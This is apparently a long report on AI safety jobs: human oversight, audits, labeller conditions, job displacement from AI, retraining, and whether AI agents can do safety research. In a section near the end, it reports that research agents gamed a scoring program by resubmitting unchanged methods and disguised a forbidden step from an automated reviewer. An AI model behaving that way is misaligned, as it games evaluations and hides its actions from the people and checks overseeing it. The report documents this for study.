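Suppose a loan program is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases. A human overseer catches half of those errors, which is better than the most experienced radiologists managed, but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the other decisions. She removes 10 errors and adds almost 10 new ones, so the bank pays her salary for almost no improvement. The more accurate the program becomes, the harder it is for her to improve on it, because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overrule by mistake.

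The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that this is enough. They argue that the Act puts the duty mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address the causes of the bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can warn a caseworker about automation bias in the manual, but her employer decides how much time she has for each file.

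Employers can improve oversight by having overseers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. They can also plant known errors to keep overseers alert and measure how many they catch, as airports do by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Vaccaro and her co-authors found that combining people with an AI system did improve results where people were better than the system to begin with, so employers could assign overseers to cases where people have an advantage, such as when an applicant can explain something that isn't in the file. Oversight also has uses besides accuracy, since someone who has lost a benefit because of a program's mistake needs a person with the authority to reverse it.

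Two-person checks give less protection than they appear to. If each person independently missed half of the false matches, together they would miss a quarter. But when both see the same high-confidence match from the machine, they are likely to make the same mistakes and so miss more than a quarter.

### Can compliance grow without reducing risk?

A company can pass an audit and still be dangerous if the audit measures the wrong thing. Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether its internal controls work. One duty is to follow a safety framework that the developer writes, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A developer with lax thresholds could pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

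The tools can also be poor. A report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, cited by the UK government, suggests that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. techUK, a trade body, says Britain has demand for assurance but not yet a credible profession to meet it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued similarly against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the chamber's witness said that without clear standards a register would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality".

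Banking is the usual warning that safety jobs outside research may achieve little. Banks employ large numbers of people to detect money laundering, yet the United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the proceeds of crime. Defenders of the system answer that it also deters criminals, an effect that seizure figures leave out and that is hard to measure.

Supporters of audits compare them with the auditing of company accounts, which also began before there were agreed standards and became more reliable as the profession developed them. Illinois developers must publish a redacted version of each report, which lets outsiders compare a company's framework with its competitors' and see if its thresholds are unusually lax. An audit can also catch simple failures, such as a test that a company promised and never ran, even when the auditor can't say how dangerous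 the model is. These arguments support audits by competent people with good access, but not using the number of auditors as a measure of safety.

### Pay and conditions

Security and compliance jobs pay well. In May 2025 the median American security analyst earned $129,180 a year and the median compliance officer $80,730, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Labelling and moderation jobs are the easiest assurance jobs to get, but working conditions in them can be much worse.

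In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers for the outsourcing company Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI. The labels helped build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers, so the work counts as AI safety under almost any definition. Several workers described lasting psychological harm. Sama said it had offered counselling, but workers told the magazine the sessions were rare and unhelpful.

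In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had traumatised them. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people, or less than $5,000 each before legal fees.

Outsourcing companies reply that they pay more than many other local employers, which is true for some workers. Pay also varies widely within labelling, since physicians and programmers can charge many times the Kenyan rate to judge answers in their own fields. But paying more than other local employers doesn't address the complaint about psychological harm. Employers could reduce that harm by blurring images, limiting the hours anyone spends on violent material and paying for independent counselling. Higher wages would also be affordable. An extra $10 an hour for 100,000 full-time labellers and moderators would cost about $2 billion a year, a small fraction of Anthropic's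 revenue alone.

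## Could workers displaced by automation move into safety work?

Some displaced workers could move into safety work, especially software engineers. Even a few hundred would matter to a field as small as safety research, but they would make almost no difference to unemployment. AI also seems to reduce hiring more than it causes dismissals, so many of the people it affects are beginners who never got the job they trained for, and safety employers already turn away many beginners.

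### What is known about job losses

Nobody directly counts American job losses from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished their position, but it doesn't record whether AI was the reason. Between 2023 and 2025, 7.4 million people lost jobs in these ways, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey period. By January 2026, 67.6 per cent of them had work again, 19.3 per cent were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force.

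Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the reasons employers give for announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026) gives another 20,992 for November. The total of about 142,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of the American labour force.

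These figures count announced cuts, and the stated reason may not be the real one. A company may blame AI rather than admit to weak sales, or it may cut jobs to pay for AI that doesn't yet do the work. The monthly figure also varies widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts for all reasons totalled 692,510 by the end of November, down 41 per cent from the year before.

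The best-known evidence of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

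Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young people came from less hiring. Their rate of leaving jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Critics quickly offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The August update tests this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect.

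| What the comparison allows for | How far the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Accounting for education halves it, and the estimate of what remains is too imprecise to rule out zero. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say the education result could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, or that AI affects young people because it can do what they learn at university. They also found that the more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

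Other analyses find less evidence that AI is displacing workers. In *هل بدأت أدلة تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي على سوق العمل في الظهور؟*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, John Burn-Murdoch finds fewer junior software jobs in several rich countries, but says most of the pattern fades outside technology and outside the United States. The decline began in 2022, when chatbots could not yet do anyone's job, and he thinks higher interest rates, inflation and uncertainty made companies cautious. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

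Two studies of individual firms support the finding about hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms' growth with their earlier growth. By late 2025, firms that had started using AI in 2023 had fallen 11 per cent further behind their earlier growth than firms that hadn't. They had hired fewer people rather than dismissed more, and the whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents. The gap was too small to show up in total Danish employment.

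Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports on interviews by Anthropic economists with staff at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's products. Only two of the companies had eliminated a job through automation and dismissed someone, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had dropped contractors, including developers, lawyers, and customer service and administrative workers. The sample was neither random nor representative.

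Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 dismissed American workers. Those the bank classed as probably displaced by AI took about a month longer than others to find work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. People aged 35 and over had the longest delays. The bank inferred displacement from the occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer abolished the post.

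There is fairly good evidence that hiring of beginners has slowed in occupations exposed to AI, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and little evidence of mass dismissals.

### Whose skills are close to safety work?

The groups below are those mentioned most often in the payroll study and the company interviews, plus experienced engineers laid off by technology companies. The matches are rough judgements.

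| Group | Nearest research work | Nearest assurance work | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young software developers | Running experiments for a senior researcher | Building test tools, junior security work | Research experience and someone to supervise them |
| Experienced software engineers | Research engineering | Securing AI systems, monitoring agents | Knowledge of which safety questions matter |
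| Customer service staff | None without years of study | Monitoring, moderation, handling complaints about automated decisions | Technical basics |
| Lawyers on contract | None, though governance work may suit them | Compliance, incident reports | Knowledge of how AI systems fail |
| Administrative and data-processing staff | None without years of study | Labelling, checking records | Specialist knowledge that makes them hard to replace |

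Only the first two groups are close to research. Safety employers most want people from the second group, who also have the best alternatives. According to International Business Times, there were 19 per cent more senior job advertisements than in January 2022, but about 4 per cent fewer entry-level ones. Advertisements for software developers had also partly recovered from their low in May 2025.

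The last row has a further problem. Qubit reports that, according to the Anthropic economists, companies can most easily give AI the tasks they could already describe exactly and hand to a contractor abroad. Labelling and fixed test procedures also fit that description, so someone who moves from data processing to labelling may soon lose the second job for the same reason as the first. Goldman Sachs found that many displaced workers, especially older ones, had moved into jobs at least as exposed to AI as the ones they lost.

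### Does retraining work?

The United States has tried retraining on a large scale, with mixed results. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The main federal workforce programme, set up under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, offered job-search help and sometimes training to almost any jobseeker. WorkAdvance and Project QUEST were much smaller and prepared people for particular industries.

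| Programme | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, Mathematica (2012) | Matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefit | Participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, Hyman (2018) | Compared workers whose cases had gone by chance to lenient or strict officials | Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years |
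| Workforce Investment Act, Mathematica (2017) | Randomly gave about 35,000 people different levels of service | Individual help from staff raised earnings; adding money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months |
| WorkAdvance, MDRC (2016) | Randomly offered places to about half of some 2,560 applicants at four providers | Earnings rose by 14 per cent, or $1,945, in the second year |
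| Project QUEST, Economic Mobility Corporation (2019) | Randomly offered places to about half of 410 applicants in San Antonio | Participants earned about $5,200 more in the ninth year |

The two studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance reach opposite conclusions, partly because they cover different periods. People earn little while they train, so four years may be too short to see the benefit. The matched group may also have had better prospects from the start, in ways that the records didn't show. Hyman's method handles this problem better, because a worker's chance of approval depended partly on which official happened to get the case. But he found that the yearly gains faded after about ten years.

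The benefit of retraining depends on the subject as well as the length of the course. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who had taken community college courses in the 1990s. A year of technical, mathematics or science courses raised long-term earnings by about 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women. Less technical courses raised earnings little or not at all. However, the workers chose their own courses, so those who chose the more technical ones may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their pay.

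WorkAdvance and Project QUEST both screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, trained them for jobs that local employers were trying to fill, helped with problems such as childcare or transport, and kept in touch with employers. Lawrence Katz and his co-authors reviewed randomised studies of such programmes and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. They concluded that the programmes raised earnings mostly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations, not just by getting more of them into work.

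The results apply only to people who passed the screening. WorkAdvance providers admitted roughly one applicant in five, so an average gain of 14 per cent doesn't show what the same course would do for everyone who applied, let alone for everyone without a job. Per Scholas in New York, which taught IT support, had the largest lasting gains, while the other three providers' early gains mostly faded.

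None of these programmes trained people for research. Project QUEST mainly prepared people for nursing and other health-care jobs, and WorkAdvance for IT support, environmental clean-up, transport, manufacturing and health care. These jobs differ from research in that they have known tasks and recognised certificates, and an employer can tell within weeks whether a new worker is good at them.

The same model could work for some assurance jobs, such as monitoring AI agents or doing junior security work. A provider would first need to find employers who expect to hire its graduates, and demand for much of this work depends on laws that governments may change. IT support was a good choice when Per Scholas taught it in the early 2010s, but young people's employment has since fallen behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work. A provider choosing a subject today would have to predict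 which entry-level technical jobs will still exist when the course ends.

### An appeal to laid-off engineers

On 20 May 2026, Meta eliminated about 8,000 jobs, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), which represents workers at Google's parent company. Two days later, a former Google employee posted on LinkedIn asking people who had lost technology jobs to consider working in AI safety. She said that anyone with five to ten years of good work in the industry was qualified for much of what the field needed, and advised them to apply for a few safety jobs alongside their normal job search.

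Her follow-up, *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, reports that after 12 days, with a small advertising grant from BlueDot, LinkedIn had displayed the post about 118,000 times and 2,200 people had opened the accompanying guide. In the first 24 hours, 27 people booked a call with her, but because of cancellations and missed appointments, she had spoken to only about 11 of them when she wrote the follow-up.

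Many callers needed an introduction to the field, though she had expected them to know the arguments about AI risk already and want help choosing a programme. People who had worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse on online platforms, tended to see AI safety as more of the same work. Their experience was close to assurance work, but she didn't know where in the field to send them and suggested policy as a possibility.

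By July, one person had been accepted for a security residency, an operations candidate had reached late-stage interviews for a job, and at least five people had applied to BlueDot. She doesn't say how many of the callers had been laid off. These results are modest, but the effort took one person a few weeks and cost little, and some of the callers might otherwise never have heard of the field. A single appeal is also too little evidence to judge what a well-funded recruitment campaign could do.

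The employee quoted earlier whose organisation had turned down exceptional applicants was replying to this appeal. The employee suggested that people start as volunteers, since independent researchers have built good tests of AI models in their own time, and added that a break from job applications might be welcome after a layoff. Volunteering can give someone work to show an employer, but it suits people with severance pay or savings better than those who need income right away. Volunteers who need guidance also compete with paid beginners for the same few supervisors.

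Employers' insistence on commitment to the cause may exclude some suitable people. According to the appeal, it is hard to give newcomers the conviction that safety organisations look for unless they already share the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The appeal treats this conviction as most important in research and least important in operations. It should matter even less in a bank's compliance department, where checking an AI system is an ordinary job.

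### The Soviet weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center is a better-funded example of moving skilled people into different work. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their pay or much of its value, and Western governments feared some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the centre, which began paying for civilian research projects in 1994.

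By the late 2000s, more than 70,000 scientists and engineers had taken part in the centre's projects, which cost around $800 million, or little more than $11,000 per person, including equipment. The projects therefore mostly supplemented other work, and participants generally stayed at their old institutes. Russia later withdrew, and the centre moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan.

The centre shows that governments can quickly find useful work for tens of thousands of experts. But these experts were already researchers with laboratories and colleagues, and most could keep using what they knew. A nuclear physicist who switches to measuring radioactive pollution changes the purpose of their work more than its methods. The closest equivalent in AI would be paying capability researchers to study safety, rather than retraining call centre workers.

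Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists to see whether the programme reduced the danger itself. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists who had received Western grants were less willing. This supports the programme, although what scientists say in a survey may not match what they would do, and those who won grants may have been less inclined to go in the first place.

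Money for such programmes can also reach the wrong people. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects in a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the scientists on them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. A fund for displaced AI workers could have the same problem, because an institute that wants money has an incentive to describe its existing staff as displaced workers.

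### How many would get through?

Nobody seems to have published a worked-out proposal to redirect the unemployed into safety research, with numbers of places, supervisors and costs. A simple calculation shows the scale such a plan could reach. If D people lose their jobs, a share b of them have a suitable background and programmes accept a share a of those, the number who enter is

E = D × b × a

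With one million displaced workers, a suitable background for 5 per cent and an acceptance rate of 3 per cent, which is within the range for research fellowships, the result is

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 1,500

These 1,500 entrants would exceed the 1,100 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in the whole field, but they would be only 0.15 per cent of the one million displaced workers. The remaining 998,500 would still need other work. If the same shares applied to the roughly 142,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, about 210 people would enter safety work.

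| Suitable background | Accepted | Entrants per million displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 10% | 3% | 3,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 100% | 50,000 |

In the last row, programmes accept everyone with a suitable background, and 95 per cent of displaced workers still don't get in. Making the programmes less selective can therefore help the field much more than it helps these workers.

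The formula also holds only if the number of places grows with the number of applicants. If there are still 1,500 places when 50,000 displaced workers join 50,000 equally good applicants, about 750 displaced workers get in, taking places that would have gone to 750 other applicants. At three beginners per supervisor, taking in 1,500 more people would require 500 supervisors with spare time.

Assurance could employ more of the displaced workers. If 20 per cent of the million could do such work after a short course and a quarter of those found a job, 50,000 would work in assurance, almost half of the middle estimate for all American assurance jobs in 2035. Even that looks optimistic, because existing security and compliance staff would probably fill many of those jobs.

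### What would a million public jobs cost?

A government could create the jobs itself. One million jobs at $80,000 a year, about what a compliance officer earns, would cost $80 billion a year in wages. That is roughly 0.25% of American GDP, and more than 500 times what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in 2025.

Wages are only part of the cost. The other inputs in this table are invented.

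| Item | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| One million workers at $80,000 | 80 |
| 100,000 supervisors at $150,000 | 15 |
| Computing and equipment, $10,000 per worker | 10 |
| Taxes the workers pay and benefits they no longer claim | −20 |
| Net cost | 85 |

Finding the supervisors would be harder than paying them. Even just one supervisor for every ten workers would mean finding about 90 times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field.

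Some of the jobs might also have existed anyway. If a city planned to hire 20 people to check its software and then hires them with federal money, the programme has relieved the city's budget without adding a job. If a share s of the jobs would have existed anyway, the net cost per additional job is

C / (J × (1 − s))

where C is the total net cost and J the number of jobs. With s at one-fifth, $85 billion buys 800,000 additional jobs at about $106,000 each. With s at one-half, each costs $170,000.

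The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act paid for about 750,000 jobs in American local government and non-profits at its peak in 1978. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, led by Richard Nathan, estimated that about a fifth of these jobs replaced ones that local governments would have paid for themselves. Some statistical studies put the share much higher. Congress ended the public jobs in the early 1980s, after complaints about waste and abuse.

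The Works Progress Administration, created in 1935, shows how large a public programme can get. It employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938, around 6 per cent of the American labour force. Most of them built or repaired public works such as roads, schools and parks. The country could use almost any amount of such work, and a foreman could see whether a crew had done it properly.

The same agency also put unemployed people to work on research. Its Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938, employed up to about 450 people to calculate tables for scientists and engineers. Many had little schooling. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch divided the calculations into steps so simple that some workers only had to add and others only had to subtract. The results were accurate enough for scientists to use for decades.

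The project is probably the best precedent for hiring unemployed people without research training to do scientific work. It succeeded because a few experts knew exactly which calculations they needed and could check the answers. Safety research has some similar tasks, such as sorting thousands of model outputs by a fixed rule. But computers took over the project's kind of arithmetic long ago, and simple steps with checkable answers are also the easiest part of safety work to automate.

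Evidence on whether public jobs help the workers is also mixed. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes from many countries and found that public-sector jobs had little or no effect, and sometimes a negative one, on whether participants later found ordinary work, whereas the effects of training grew over two years or more. But a job can improve someone's life while it lasts. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner studied the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, where the employment service guaranteed work to the long-term unemployed from 2020, and found that participants had higher incomes, better daily routines and more social contact.

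Neither donors nor any single AI company could pay for a million jobs. Anthropic's entire revenue for the first nine months of 2026 wouldn't cover half a year of those wages. A national programme would have to be funded by general taxation or a broad levy on AI use. An AI regulator could more naturally fund a smaller number of assurance jobs by charging fees to the companies it oversees, which is how the American nuclear regulator recovers nearly all its budget. These fees would pay for as many inspectors as the inspections required, regardless of how many people were out of work.

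### Retraining or a stronger safety net?

Supporters of targeted retraining can cite the sector programmes, which raised earnings by screening and training people for known vacancies. Governments also have their own reason to want more people who can check AI systems. A programme that paid a few thousand experienced engineers while they learned, and gave them jobs at the end, would be small enough to test properly. Its organisers could assign places by lottery among equally qualified applicants and, three years later, compare those who got a place with those who did not.

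The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special programmes for workers displaced by AI because nobody knows who those workers will be. It gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiologists are now in greater demand than ever, so subsidised retraining for them would have been wasted. The article rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and recommends repairing unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

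This is a good argument against building a large retraining scheme around a forecast. It is a weaker argument against a small scheme for people who have already lost their jobs and have skills that safety employers want. Unemployment insurance can support such a scheme by giving people some months to study, if the rules let them study while they claim.

The evidence that AI affects employment is strongest for new graduates, but those who can't find a first job have usually not earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. One reader of the article made this point and added that benefits last only about half a year. The reader expected AI to replace human labour altogether, which would make a short-term benefit inadequate. The article had already noted that earlier predictions of this kind had failed, and that most people found other work after industrial robots arrived between 1990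 and 2007. Past technologies are weak evidence about an AI that could do any job, but nothing in the 2026 employment figures suggests that AI has replaced human labour on that scale yet.

Fear of further automation may discourage workers from retraining. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) describes "anticipatory helplessness", in which workers don't retrain because they expect AI to take the new job before they are ready for it. That is a reasonable worry for someone considering two years of study to become an AI tester.

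### Could displaced workers reduce AI risk through politics?

Sterri and Skjelbred propose that displaced workers could instead help build public support for a lasting international ban on research into the most advanced AI. They think preventing human extinction may require such a ban, and that it needs far more support than safety advocates can muster. AI accidents might create that support, but a serious one may not happen before it is too late, and companies can dismiss a small one as a fault they have fixed. Widespread job losses are harder to explain away, and would also bring in trade unions, which have many members and experience of organising across borders.

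In this argument, displaced workers can influence AI risk without learning interpretability or passing a fellowship's coding test. A million angry voters may have more effect on what governments allow than 1,500 additional researchers have on what is technically possible. Sterri and Skjelbred also hope that unions would distinguish safety research from capability research, so that safety research could continue while capability research stopped. They admit that unions might distrust both, because successful safety research could lead to the systems that replace union members.

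The proposal depends on job losses coming quickly. According to the proposal, if they come gradually, workers find other jobs, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date. So far, the American and Danish data look much more like the gradual case. When a company hires four graduates instead of ten, it dismisses nobody, and the six it would otherwise have hired don't know that they missed out and have no shared workplace in which to organise.

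Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on a shock, so they suggest that people worried about AI might for a time support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They concede that this is ethically dubious, but defend it partly by arguing that society already lets firms replace workers with machines because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. However, their plan differs from a firm's decision to automate to cut costs because it requires displaced workers to suffer, since comfortable workers wouldn't protest. It also relies on some activists speeding up automation while others organise its victims, and would probably collapse if the victims found out.

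Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge further dangers. Sudden unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, or raise the risk of war. Dangerous systems might also arrive before companies had automated enough jobs to cause a backlash. They answer that investors will want profitable products first, so widespread automation should come before dangerous systems. This argument was more convincing when AI companies had little revenue. Investors have since put enormous sums into developing more capable models, while employment across the economy has hardly changed.

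Unions and safety advocates could act on the less extreme part of the argument without making unemployment worse, by campaigning together now for laws that both want, such as independent audits or human review of automated decisions about hiring and dismissal. Those laws would also create some assurance jobs. However, Sterri and Skjelbred hope to turn anger over unemployment into a ban, so on their reasoning a large public programme that gave displaced workers well-paid safety jobs would have the drawback of reducing that anger.

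## Will AI do the safety research itself?

AI that can replace many skilled workers may also be able to do much of the safety research, so people could become available for the field just as it stops needing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Someone who starts a two-year course in January 2027 would finish ten months after that date, while an experienced engineer who starts at the same time and needs only three months of preparation could work in the field for almost a year before it. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and if OpenAI reached it three years late, the student would have about two years of work and the engineer almost four.

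The timing problem arises only if several assumptions hold together.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| AI that can do displaced workers' jobs can also do safety research | Those jobs have clear instructions and checkable results, and much safety research doesn't |
| AI takes over the research soon after the workers become available | Layoffs come years earlier, so people have time to train and work |
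| AI research costs less than human research of the same quality | Computing power is scarce and other uses pay more for it |
| AI leaves no step that needs a person | Someone still has to choose the problems or judge the results |
| People are willing to rely on the results | Developers, governments or the public insist on human checks |

### AI agents against 28 researchers

The strongest evidence for the first assumption comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with freely available weights. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic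 staff took part in the study.

Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. After seeing how its own and the other agents' methods had done, it tried again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model was honest in 60 per cent of cases and training raised that to 80 per cent, the method achieved half the possible improvement. Agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, and the scoring program multiplied the scores together, so a method that failed to improve the result on one test scored zero overall. The program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

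The agents' methods reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

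Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs many times. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, though a second attempt might have fixed this. A fairer test would give people the same scoring program, computing power and 48 hours that the agents had.

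The AI side also had more chances to get a high score by luck. Its result is the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it really was, and the best of four about 3 points better.

The agents relied on human research too. Ninety-eight per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, which built on published work. Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results, but all the agents had already read the literature.

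The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Each cost about $4 an hour, not including the chips used for training, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Automated monitors found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. In others, they disguised a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. None of the methods reported as the best relied on cheating that the monitors had found. However, the monitors could have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

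A smaller trial more closely resembled the work of a frontier lab. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was trying to raise that audit score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

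### What the labs report about their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

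Claude also wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model from April suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for its best model in November 2025. Because the company picked only moments when people had gone wrong, the test shows progress between models but not that a model has better judgement than a researcher overall.

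OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". This system can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

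That spending has recently doubled roughly every month, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The pace can't last long, since another year of it would raise spending from $600 to about $2.5 million per researcher per day. Spending also doesn't measure discoveries, because a researcher who runs ten agents on a bad idea spends more than one who runs a single agent on a good idea.

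Epoch AI has also made an outside estimate of the engineering time AI saves, based on the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of their working days produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI used language models to estimate these times and treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved.

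OpenAI's figures also show that the agents still depend on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

### Where AI researchers failed

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

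The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but tested these hypotheses on small datasets, some artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

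More feedback wouldn't necessarily have helped. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended accepting a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and found nearly all the same failures. The study covers only two papers, though, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers plan further tests with newer models, which could do better.

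Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues. The two studies gave it different tools, but their results probably differ mainly because of the type of task. An agent correcting a known fault gets a score within the hour, while one working on an open question has to notice for itself when its experiment is too small to show anything.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear success criteria, from "fuzzy" tasks, which don't, and argues that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capability research does. A capability team can measure whether a model solves more problems, but an alignment team can't directly test whether a model would do something harmful in a situation too dangerous to set up. It has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how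 much they reveal about what the model would do.

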